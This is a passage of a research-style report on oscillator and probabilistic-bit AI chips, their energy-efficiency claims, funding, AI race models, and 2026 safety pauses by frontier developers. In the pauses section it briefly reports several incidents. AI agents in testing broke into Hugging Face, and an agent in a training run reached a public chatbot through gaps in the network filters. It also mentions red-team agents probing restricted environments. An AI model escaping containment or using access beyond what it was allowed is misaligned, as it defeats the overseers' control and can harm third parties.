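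Suppose two oscillators have natural speeds that differ by 1 radian per second. If the coupling strength is 1 in both directions, the faster one settles 30 degrees ahead of the other. At a strength of 2 the gap is about 14 degrees, and below 0.5 the two never synchronize. The couplings therefore determine the final pattern of phases, and they act like the weights in an ordinary neural network.

Unconventional AI released an image generator called Un-0 in June 2026. Live Science's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient* explains how it works. The model starts with a large pool of oscillators at random phases and a smaller group whose phases represent a type of image, such as shoes or trains. The small group pulls the pool towards a matching pattern. The system then records all the phases, and a decoder turns them into pixels. On an oscillator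 chip, the oscillators would settle into the pattern physically, while a digital computer has to calculate that process in many small steps.

So far Un-0 has run only as a digital simulation. *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series* (Deutscher, 2026) describes six versions, with between 1,024 and 16,384 simulated oscillators. The company scored them by Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far a set of generated images differs statistically from real ones, so lower is better. On small colour pictures in ten categories, the score improved from 11.01 to 8.76 as the number of oscillators rose from 1,024 to 4,096. On a larger and more varied collection, it improved from 8.41 with 6,656 oscillators to 6.74 with 16,384.

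The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model, built on an oscillator architecture* describes these results as comparable to Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. The company is more modest on its blog, where it says that Un-0 matches the quality that today's leading methods had when they first appeared, and that conventional generators still produce better images and use their parameters more efficiently.

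A chip would also face a limit that a simulation doesn't. Connecting each of 16,384 oscillators to every other would take about 134 million links. *Generative Models on Analog Hardware with Dynamics* (Wang, 2026) found that practical designs need sparse connections and low-precision couplings. (Sara Achour, a co-founder of Unconventional AI, is a co-author.) Two changes recovered some of the ability lost to these constraints. Extra oscillators that don't appear in the output gave the network more room to compute, and switching coupling values partway through a run let it handle different stages differently. On one toy problem, four sets of couplings cut the error by about half compared with a single set.

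### Computing with randomness

Extropic's basic component is a probabilistic bit, or p-bit, a circuit whose output jumps between 0 and 1 because of electrical noise. A digital chip has to calculate random numbers, but a p-bit gets them almost free. Its neighbours influence how often it reads 1. In the standard model of such a circuit, the chance of a 1 is

1 / (1 + e^(−h)),

where h is a fixed bias plus the couplings from all the neighbours that currently read 1. Take a p-bit with a bias of −1 and two neighbours, coupled to it with strengths 2 and 1. When both neighbours read 0, it reads 1 about 27% of the time. When only the first reads 1, the figure is 73%, and when both do, it is 88%.

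A large network of p-bits keeps switching between patterns, and some patterns occur much more often than others. Training adjusts the couplings between p-bits so that the common patterns resemble the training data. Reading the chip then gives a new sample, such as an image.

Language models need ordinary numbers more than random bits, so Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) proposes averaging many readings. The readings can come from one p-bit or from a bundle of them. Even low precision takes many readings. If a p-bit reads 1 half the time, averaging 256 independent readings leaves a typical error of about 3 percentage points, roughly half a step at 4-bit precision.

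### What the efficiency claims compare

Unconventional AI's thousandfold figure is a target, which Krishnamoorthy's slides for the company, *Unconventional AI*, give as "1000x efficiency in 5 years". If the baseline is the digital chips of 2025, and digital chips keep improving by 40% a year, the advantage would be about 190-fold when the company reached its goal.

Extropic's best-known figure is ten times larger. It comes from a paper by researchers from the company and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, summarised in The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Propose Thermodynamic Computing Architecture That Could Dramatically Reduce AI Energy Use*. According to IO+'s *New computer architecture aims to make AI more energy-efficient* (2026), the team described a design and ran simulations, and a commercial chip seems years away.

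| Source | Claimed saving | Task | Compared with | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnamoorthy | 1,000-fold | AI in general | Not specified | Company goal |
| Wang | About 100-fold | Small images of digits and clothing | Digital generators | Estimate for an oscillator design |
| The Quantum Insider | About 10,000-fold | A simple image benchmark | Graphics processors | Estimate for a proposed p-bit design |
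| Extropic | Over 100-fold | Running transformer-like models | Nvidia's H100 processor | Estimate for p-bit chips plus digital helpers |

None of the four figures was measured on a complete machine doing useful work. The tasks and baselines also differ, so the rows can't be ranked against each other. Still, Extropic's estimated saving is about a hundred times smaller for transformers, the type of model behind most commercial AI, than for simple images.

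Part of the reason may be that transformers don't suit the hardware. Each p-bit on Extropic's Z1 chip has only 16 couplings, while a transformer multiplies by large, dense tables of weights. The company therefore designed a sparser kind of model, in which each output depends on four inputs through 4-bit weights. Programmable digital chips on the same board do whatever Z1 can't. A buyer would need to compare this arrangement with the best dense model that gives answers of the same quality, because graphics processors do dense multiplication well.

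Both companies have made some hardware. Extropic says in *Thermodynamic Computing From Zero to One* that its circuits perform sampling tasks with orders of magnitude less energy than the state of the art. That claim is about a component, and sampling is only one part of running a model. Reuters reported in *Unconventional AI buys Israeli chip startup NeuReality to speed product development* that Unconventional AI had made its first test chip by late October 2026 and had nearly completed a second, but gave no energy measurement for either.

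### What investors are paying for

Unconventional AI raised $475 million in December 2025, about two months after its founding, at a valuation of $4.5 billion. The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and Jeff Bezos took part. Naveen Rao, the chief executive, invested $10 million of his own money. He had sold the chip company Nervana to Intel for about $400 million and the AI software company MosaicML to Databricks for $1.3 billion, so some of the valuation probably reflects confidence in him rather than in computing with oscillators.

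On 26 October 2026, the company announced that it was buying NeuReality, an Israeli chip startup founded in 2019. Globes' *Energy efficient chip co Unconventional AI buys Israel's NeuReality* cites market estimates of $150–200 million in cash and shares, which neither company confirmed. About 40 people from NeuReality will join a similar number in California. Rao had been an early investor in NeuReality and sat on its board, so he had an interest in both sides of the deal. He told Reuters that the company had planned on three years of research and five years to a product, but AI tools had sped up the work and it now needed people who could turn designs into products.

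Other companies working with unusual physics have raised less. Normal Computing (2026) announced $50 million in March, bringing its total to more than $85 million. It also sells software for designing conventional chips, which gives it a business to fall back on. Extropic (2026) announced a letter of intent, signed in July, for up to $75 million from the US Department of Commerce, though this is not yet an award. The money would come from one of several government programmes that support new kinds of chip.

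Etched, by comparison, sells specialised digital hardware for running existing models, and Hinton is one of its investors. Etched (2026) reported $800 million in funding, a working chip and more than $1 billion in signed contracts. Its valuation in December 2025 was $5 billion, slightly higher than Unconventional AI's in the same month. Investors are evidently willing to fund a radical design years before it has customers, but customers are signing contracts for machines that run the copyable models they already use.

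### The couplings are still files

None of this money is going to mortal hardware, because in both designs the learned knowledge is a list of coupling strengths that developers find using ordinary computers.

The public download page for Unconventional AI's *Un-0* hosts the trained versions of the model as files, so anyone can run the same simulated oscillators with the same couplings. Wang describes two ways to put such values into a physical device. Digital-to-analog converters can load them while the device runs, or the manufacturer can fix them during fabrication. Either way, the same couplings can go into any number of chips. Switching couplings partway through a run requires the device to hold several sets of values and apply them on schedule, which is easiest if they come from a digital memory.

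Extropic's couplings are tunable too, and the company describes the distributions its chips sample from as programmable. It has released the weights of one of its larger Z1T models for anyone to download.

Neither company has published a test in which it trained a network on one physical chip and moved the result to another. The transfer may not be perfect. Z1 runs its transistors below their normal switching voltage, where current depends exponentially on voltage, so small manufacturing differences can have large effects. Averaging removes random noise, but not a p-bit's consistent bias toward 1. Oscillators have a similar weakness if their natural speeds vary from chip to chip. The companies could calibrate each chip, as IBM does, or train models to tolerate the variation.

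Both startups have a strong commercial reason to make copying work. Unconventional AI plans to run its own chips and sell the answers over the internet, so every chip must be able to handle any customer's request. If each chip had learned separately, two customers making the same request could get answers of different quality, and a failed chip would take down part of the service. Success for either company would probably make copyable AI cheaper, and so make it harder for non-copyable hardware to compete.

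### When power is the limit

The best economic argument for efficient hardware is that it gets more work out of a limited power supply, whatever electricity costs. Suppose a company has a site with 100 megawatts of power and cannot get more. It can run about 9,300 servers that draw 10.8 kilowatts each, including cooling. If new hardware does the same work with a tenth of the energy, the site can do ten times as much work, provided the company can afford the extra machines and has room for them.

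Rao made this case at a conference in San Francisco in April 2026. According to the South Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo, he said that in the past five years people in the industry have started describing data centres by megawatts instead of floor space or number of processors. He also said that raising electricity production by 10–20% takes twenty years. The newspaper puts generating capacity at about 1,000 gigawatts in the United States and 9,000 worldwide, and cites forecasts that AI will need several hundred gigawatts more within a decade.

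Rao is selling a solution to the power shortage, so his account of it needs checking, but other companies' plans are consistent with it. The Next Web reports that American utilities plan to spend nearly $1.5 trillion on infrastructure by 2030, largely because of demand from AI data centres. Etched says it is on a path to gigawatt scale in 2027. A gigawatt would power about 93,000 of the servers in the example above.

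The forecasts don't show that power has already stopped AI from growing. Epoch AI's estimates, given earlier, are that computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year and chip efficiency improved by 40%. If both are right, the power supplying AI chips must have grown by a factor of about 1.9 in a year, though companies may well have wanted more.

### Electricity is a small part of the bill

Energy efficiency matters much less where a company can get as much power as it wants. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that energy made up only a few percent of the cost of training a frontier model, and that most of the money went on chips, other equipment and staff.

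A rough calculation gives a similar answer for running models on current equipment. A server with eight processors that draws 10.8 kilowatts uses 1.35 kilowatts per processor. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs 11 cents an hour, or about 5% of the price if the processor rents for $2 an hour. The share would rise to 11% if the processor rented for $1, and more expensive power would also raise it.

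If a site spends $100 million a year, including $5 million on electricity, hardware that uses 90% less energy would cut the electricity bill to $500,000 and the total to $95.5 million, a saving of 4.5%. Even hardware that used no energy would save only 5%. The 4.5% saving would disappear if the new machines raised the site's other costs by about 4.7%, whether through higher prices, lower reliability or the need to train each device separately.

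The efficient hardware is worth much more if the site can't get more power. Suppose the site sells its work for $120 million a year, for a profit of $20 million. With the efficient hardware, it can do ten times the work under the same power limit. If customers buy ten times as much at the same price, revenue rises to $1.2 billion. Electricity still costs $5 million and other costs rise tenfold to $950 million, which leaves a profit of $245 million. Profit is about twelve times as high, compared with the earlier 4.5% cut in costs, because the hardware lets the site expand without more power.

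The company could instead keep its digital machines and pay twice the normal price for extra power. Each additional unit of work would then cost $105 million instead of $100 million, and total profit would be $155 million. That is well over half of what the efficient hardware would have brought in, and the company wouldn't have to wait for a new invention. Expansion would stay profitable until the extra power cost five times the normal price.

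In 2024 xAI powered its first data centre in Memphis partly with gas turbines brought to the site, because the local grid could not yet supply enough electricity. The same year Microsoft agreed to buy twenty years of output from a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner plans to restart. Turbines pollute and usually cost more to run than a grid connection, and restarting a reactor takes years. But when electricity is 5% of the bill, a frontier developer can accept a high price for it far more easily than a delay.

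Companies that generate their own power still need fuel, and they may face turbine shortages or communities that refuse permission. If demand does grow by several hundred gigawatts and Rao is right about the pace of construction, efficiency will become much more valuable. Even so, he doesn't expect his chips to replace graphics processors everywhere at first. He told Dong-A Ilbo that very fast conventional arithmetic will remain important for some time, and that his company's hardware will probably start where existing chips work poorly.

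### What a shortage would do for mortal hardware

A severe power shortage would help efficient copyable chips much more than mortal ones, because mortal devices have to use scarce power for learning. In the earlier example with 100,000 machines, training took 10^15 joules and each digital machine drew 10 kilowatts. Over five years, a digital machine uses about 1.6 × 10^12 joules to run, and its share of the training adds less than 1%. A mortal device that learned everything for itself would use more than 99.8% of its lifetime energy on learning.

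Suppose that a copyable analog chip and a mortal device are both 1,000 times as efficient as digital hardware, at learning as well as running. With the same supply of electricity, the copyable chips would do 1,000 times as much useful work as the digital fleet. The mortal devices would do only about 1.6 times as much, even if we ignore the centuries each would need to finish learning. If distillation cut the learning each device needs to 1%, the mortal devices would do about 136 times as much work as the digital fleet. This estimate counts the energy to train one digital teacher but not the energy it uses to produce answers. That would be a large gain over today's machines, but a company short of power could get about seven times as much work from the copyable chips.

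## Companies acting alone: what safety pledges and pauses show

A developer short of electricity would choose copyable chips over mortal ones. It might still build mortal hardware for safety, but its rivals could then overtake it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem, in which every precaution slows a developer down.

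### A race in which caution costs speed

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team gets 1 if it wins with a working AI, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

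μ controls how much capability matters. When μ is large, the teams' capabilities usually differ widely, so cutting safety rarely changes who wins and teams have less reason to take risks.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the cut gains it εse/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. That costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

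s = μ/(en),

or at total safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, safety is 0.5 and a disaster follows half the time. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Situation | Teams know nothing | Each team knows its own capability | Teams know all capabilities |
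|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Risk rises when teams know how strong they are relative to their rivals, because they can tell when cutting safety might help them win. A team that knows it is weak will cut safety to have any chance, and a leader that sees a close rival will do the same to stay ahead.

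Extra teams usually raise the risk too, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

When teams know everyone's capability, the model also gives the highest safety level a leader can choose without being undercut. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The second team can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, so its AI would work with a probability of at most s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the second team. That is the better choice for the second team as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level up to Δ against a bitter rival (e =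 1) and up to 2Δ against a milder one (e = 0.5).

### Three regimes for hardware

Armstrong and colleagues wrote about precautions in general. Below, this report extends their work to hardware, using numbers invented for illustration. It treats mortal hardware as a precaution with a safety tax, which can be measured in lost time or lost sales.

If mortal hardware is cheaper than digital hardware and learns as fast, a company can choose it without putting itself at a competitive disadvantage. Some of the small sensors discussed earlier might meet this condition.

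If switching to mortal hardware sets the leading developer back by less than its lead, it can switch alone and stay in front. A developer with a three-month lead that loses two months by switching would still be a month ahead. It would have to care about safety to switch, because staying digital would keep the full three months. The benefit would also be smaller than in the original model, because real rivals would keep running their own copyable models. In the original model, the race ends with the first AI, so the losers' designs don't matter.

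The hard case is a tax larger than the margin. Suppose two equal developers, A and B, share a market worth 100. A developer that goes mortal alone loses 20 of its 50 to the other. Each developer that stays digital adds an independent 10% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The expected payoffs, with A's first, are:

| | B chooses mortal | B chooses digital |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses mortal** | 50, 50 | 27, 63 |
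| **A chooses digital** | 63, 27 | 40.5, 40.5 |

If B goes mortal, A gets 63 by staying digital and 50 by going mortal. If B stays digital, A gets 40.5 by staying digital and 27 by going mortal. A therefore stays digital in either case, and so does B, although both would be better off if they went mortal together.

A's best choice changes if it thinks disaster is more likely. If each digital developer adds a 35% risk, A does best by matching B. It gets 50 instead of 45.5 by following B to mortal hardware, and about 21 instead of 19.5 by joining B on digital. At 50%, A prefers mortal hardware whatever B does. With these payoffs, matching B becomes A's best choice at a risk of about 29%, and mortal hardware becomes its best choice regardless of B at about 40%.

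Even this table overstates the case for mortal hardware. Its figures are based on the assumptions that the market stays worth 100 when both developers sell a weaker product, and that mortal hardware removes the whole risk, which nobody has shown.

Other race models have a similar middle range, in which each side's best choice depends on the other's. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game by Domingos and Han in which two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe move advances a company by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and the company ahead at the end takes a prize. Unsafe moves raise a company's chance of losing everything it has earned.

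*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) works out what companies should do in such a game if they have to stick to one strategy. A safe company earns 59 on average against another safe company but only 5.4 against an unsafe one. If constant unsafe play carries less than a 51.5% risk of losing everything, the only stable outcome is that both companies play unsafe. Above 92.1%, both play safe, and in between either outcome is stable. These thresholds depend on the rewards the researchers chose. The finding that falling behind drives unsafe development matters more for hardware, because a developer that adopted a slower design alone would soon fall behind.

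Frontier developers seem to be in the hard case. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In the earlier example, a single mortal device would need about 32 years to learn what a frontier model knows, even if distillation cut the work to 1%. A much better learning method could shorten that time, but it would have to be more than a hundred times faster to fit within a three-month lead.

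### What companies gave up in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company requires as its models become more capable. It used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, but Version 3.0, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That is close to the rule for the second regime, in which a developer accepts a safety tax only when its margin can cover it. In June, Anthropic called for a plan to slow or pause AI if society couldn't manage it, but warned that a developer slowing down alone could make things less safe if less cautious ones carried on (The Irish Times, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development*, 2026).

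Events later in the year suggest the opposite. OpenAI slowed its own work in August, after AI agents it was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, also cites early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety policy. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Axios reported a two-week pause.

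The next pause began on 20 September. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, says that an agent in a training run had reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network filters. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes. The company abandoned that run and stopped training its most capable models, but ChatGPT stayed available. Training resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

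OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still listed the model as an example of one the company had held back.

Anthropic made its largest concession on 30 November, when Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay was mainly meant to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. *Anthropic is pausing the release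 of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Both measures were still in force in early December.

### How much the pauses cost

A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. It may also set a company back further than it once would have. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that pace holds for the next model, a six-week delay would lose about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025.

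Anthropic accepted this safety tax without any assurance that its rivals would do the same, and it did more in November than its February policy seems to have required. So companies will sometimes accept a safety tax on their own, even when the race is close, and a simple reading of the payoff table would be too pessimistic.

The delay probably set the company back by less than six weeks, though. Smaller research projects continued during the delay and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company's shares also rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's price can move for many reasons, but a company loses less from a delay than the lost weeks suggest if its customers and shareholders reward caution.

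OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence of voluntary restraint, because they followed failures that could have exposed the company to lawsuits, regulation and further break-ins. Stopping to fix a leaking test environment can be in a company's interest whatever its rivals do. OpenAI does say that the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it can't tell whether other developers hold themselves to comparable standards (OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*). That uncertainty about other developers is the difficulty in the payoff table, where a developer's best choice may depend on what it expects the other to do.

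At least one rival may not have slowed down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost that needs better confirmation, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

Amodei argues that one company's restraint can spread without an agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices attract staff and customers, and rivals copy those practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practices.

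The record on embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a company with an employee's access, supports him in part. Anthropic committed to having them and OpenAI followed. But the blogger thezvi says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither has given them the full access it promised, partly because companies have intellectual property to hide. If companies limit a few observers' access to protect trade secrets, they would resist a promise to give up copying far more strongly.

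Amodei says that the Race to the Top works best for the leading company, because it has more influence over the others. A developer that lost its lead by choosing slower, mortal hardware would lose some of that influence, and its rivals would see a reason to avoid the design. UA.News also quotes Amodei as saying that only a law can ensure widespread compliance.

### Why a pause is easier to accept than slower hardware

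A pause delays a developer by a fixed amount, whereas slower hardware adds to the delay for as long as the developer uses it. A developer that improves its models 10% more slowly than a rival falls behind by six weeks of progress every 60 weeks. This is equivalent to repeating Anthropic's delay about every 14 months, and it would eliminate a three-month lead in two and a half years. The earlier estimates suggest a mortal frontier system would be slower by far more than 10%.

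A company can also end a pause whenever it likes. OpenAI still had its models, chips and data on 1 October, and Anthropic can start pretraining in January or wait longer. Leaving mortal hardware would be slower, because the company would have to order digital chips again and either train new models for them or distill what the mortal machines had learned. Moving to mortal hardware would also be slow. Unconventional AI, whose oscillator chips would still run copyable models, initially planned to take five years to develop a product. A developer could keep using digital chips while it waited, so not all of that time would be lost, but it would be betting years ahead on how its rivals would behave.

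Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show why it matters that a paused firm can resume development. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a constant rate, slower than full-speed development. When the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm that pauses keeps its capability and can resume at any time.

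When the danger is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both stable, and at high levels only keeping pace is. Suppose the firms start level with each other and with safety research, and their profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced and by 6% if they kept pace. Keeping pace together is then worth more than racing together once the danger of racing is equivalent to a disaster rate of about 4% a year, the difference between the two growth rates. Racing can remain stable above that level, because a firm that expects its rival to race may still do better by racing too.

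The threat of a future race can persuade both firms to hold back now. A developer with digital chips can make that threat because it can resume at full speed if its rival cheats. If it rebuilds its business around mortal hardware, it loses that ability, and its rival has less to fear from pressing ahead.

Irreversibility could help in one situation, when each developer prefers to match the other, as in the payoff table with a 35% risk. If A switches to mortal hardware and clearly can't switch back, B gets 50 by following and 45.5 by staying digital, so it should follow. A pause would give B less assurance, because A could resume the next week. But at a 10% risk, B would do better to stay digital and get 63. Before switching, a developer would therefore have to be confident that its rival also thought the risk of disaster was high.

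Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a cheating firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, teams take more risks when they know more. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can use information to decide whether to gamble but not to respond to a rival's move.

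OpenAI acted on the more hopeful view when it published internal measurements of how well its models predict text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledging that the figures would let competitors see where OpenAI stood. Pachocki thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Publishing the figures will reduce the danger if rivals respond with restraint, but could increase it if a rival sees it is falling behind and cuts corners.

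### Protecting a model from theft

A company might also want non-copyable hardware for selfish reasons, most obviously to protect its models from theft, and that would reduce the safety tax. At least one frontier developer will evidently give up time and money to make its models harder to steal. Anthropic delayed its next model partly to protect the weights, and UA.News reports that the company now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

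Mortal hardware could offer similar protection for products that leave the developer's hands. Someone who extracts the weights from a digital household robot could load them into any number of others. A thief who took a mortal robot would have just one, with knowledge that might not work in another. The manufacturer would also sell more units, since customers couldn't move what an old robot had learned into a cheap replacement. (Customers would presumably want a lower price in return.)

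Rivals could still buy a non-copyable machine and copy much of its capability by distillation. A developer worried mainly about competitors would therefore get less protection than one worried about leaked weights. It could get some of that protection with copyable AI by encrypting the weights, or by keeping the model in its own data centre and selling only the answers. Either method would keep all the benefits of copying.

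None of this gives a company much reason to destroy its own master copy. Suppose a theft would cost a developer $2 billion in lost business and has a 5% chance of happening each year. Removing that risk would be worth up to $100 million a year. But without a master copy, the developer would have to teach every new device from scratch or from another device that might fail. If replacing lost knowledge cost $1 billion, doing so once in ten years would cancel the entire benefit. These figures are also invented, but copying would be worth even more to a company with thousands of devices.

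The theft of a model may harm society more than it harms the developer. If a stolen model helped criminals attack hospitals, most of the harm would fall on people who had never done business with its maker. A company that counts only its own losses will spend too little on preventing theft, and would be even less likely to give up its master copy for the public's sake.

Developers also use copies to make their systems safer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that before OpenAI resumed training in October, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, then fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI responded to its models' escapes by cutting its training clusters off from the internet and watching the models more closely. It tried to control where copies could go while keeping the ability to make them.

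A company that wanted the commercial benefits of non-copyable products would probably do something similar. It could sell mortal devices and keep the digital teacher that trained them in a guarded data centre, but the teacher would still be worth stealing.

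## States: national chip programmes and the prospects for a joint restriction

Governments can fund research for years before it has any customers, and they can bind their companies by law. A state that wants unconventional hardware for its own reasons might therefore build mortal machines that no company would sell. The United Kingdom and China both fund hardware that is inspired by the brain or computes with analog physics.

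### Britain's search for cheaper computing

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British government body that funds high-risk research. *Unlocking AI compute hardware at 1/1000th the cost* (Bramhavar, 2023) sets out the thesis behind ARIA's Scaling Compute programme, which Bramhavar directs. Unlike computers, he writes, natural systems don't separate computing from memory, work with noise instead of suppressing it, and don't operate in fixed time steps. He hopes that hardware with all three properties could run AI at a thousandth of today's cost.

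The programme launched with £42 million for four years, according to Data Center Dynamics. ARIA's *Scaling Compute* now puts the funding at nearly £100 million. Half of that is for a testing laboratory, for which the government has provided another £20 million.

Bramhavar's starting point is close to Hinton's. He cites Hinton's forward-forward algorithm as a possible alternative to backpropagation, but notes that such methods were still unproven at scale. His reasons are different, though. He wants to lower costs, reduce dependence on the most advanced chip factories and open up a market he expects to be worth trillions of pounds. In *Moving Targets in AI* (2025), he describes the underlying problem as a shortage of computing power relative to demand. Solving it would give the world more AI, whereas people who favour mortal hardware for safety hope for less.

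The projects ARIA chose also favour copyable designs. The agency says in *A deep dive on Scaling Compute* (2024) that it concentrated on large-scale, centralised training and on circuits that factories can already mass-produce. Of the first 12 projects, two build simulators, two improve the connections between chips and eight develop new ways to compute. One of the eight belongs to Fractile, a British company that wants to run frontier models on analog memory grids, so it has to load weights trained by others. Normal Computing is building chips that invert matrices and aims to use about a thousandth of the energy that graphics processors need.

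The project closest to mortal hardware is on equilibrium propagation, the local learning method described earlier. Benjamin Scellier, a co-author of the 2026 ImageNet experiment, leads it for Rain AI. ARIA says the project aims to show "through simulations" that analog networks as large as modern AI models could learn this way. Because these networks are simulated, their weights can be copied like any other file.

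By September 2026 the programme had moved towards testing whole systems. ARIA's *Scaling Compute* (2026) describes plans for a new experimental rack every six months. The first three test older graphics processors, mixtures of different chips, and optical switches that connect chips. ARIA lists a fourth, built around optical processors from Lumai, a company that claims to cut data-centre power by 90%. That would be an energy advantage of 10, far below 1,000, and the September update reports no measured saving close to the original target.

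Outside users must be able to run AI models on every rack so that ARIA can compare each rack with commercial systems. A mortal device would have to learn the task for itself before it could be included in the comparison.

### The sovereignty argument

The British government announced a larger plan in June 2026. The government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* puts the total at £1.1 billion, including £750 million for a national AI supercomputer due in 2030. The government will spend £400 million of that on new types of chip. It has committed £150 million of this in advance to chips for running trained models, provided they outperform the best available hardware.

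The stated motives are growth, jobs, national security and control over technology. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said countries that control AI hardware "will hold the keys to the future". The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* supports the concern about control with the case of British firms that had started to build products on a foreign frontier model when a decision made abroad abruptly ended their access.

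Copyable weights are very well suited to giving a state control over its AI. A country that holds the weights of a capable model can back them up, run them on chips from several suppliers and replace a broken machine within hours. A mortal machine in Britain would also be safe from being switched off from abroad, but each replacement would need a teacher, and if the best teacher was a foreign model, its owner could refuse access. Wanting control over AI is therefore a good reason for a state to buy domestic chips, but not to give up copying.

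### China's brain-inspired machines

Zhejiang University's Darwin chips imitate neurons that communicate in brief pulses, or spikes, an approach called neuromorphic computing. A simulated neuron adds up incoming spikes, fires when the total passes a threshold, and then resets. Chips like these can save energy because a connection needs to do work only when a spike arrives.

*Darwin3* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2023) presents a chip with up to 2.35 million spiking neurons. The chip can learn while running, by strengthening or weakening a connection according to the timing of the spikes on either side of it. It does this digitally, with instructions that load parameters, calculate new weights and write values back to memory. By Kleiner's definition this is immortal computation, so the weights should be easy to copy even though they are learned on the chip.

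Two larger machines use the same chip:

- **DarwinWafer** puts 64 of the chips on one 300-millimetre wafer, which shortens the connections between them. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *DarwinWafer*, measured a typical power of about 100 watts and 4.9 picojoules for each synaptic operation, the work that one connection does when a spike arrives.
- **Darwin Monkey**, also called Wukong, has 960 chips and more than two billion neurons. It draws about 2,000 watts, according to Zhejiang University.

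The wafer's energy per operation isn't especially low. The 7-nanometre digital chip discussed earlier used 1.31 picojoules for a 32-bit operation, although the two kinds of operation aren't equivalent and Darwin3 uses an older 22-nanometre process. Any large saving has to come from doing fewer operations or moving less data. The wafer also uses nearly 800,000 times as much power per connection as a brain, based on 6.4 billion connections for the wafer and the 10^15 that Zhu and colleagues assume for a brain.

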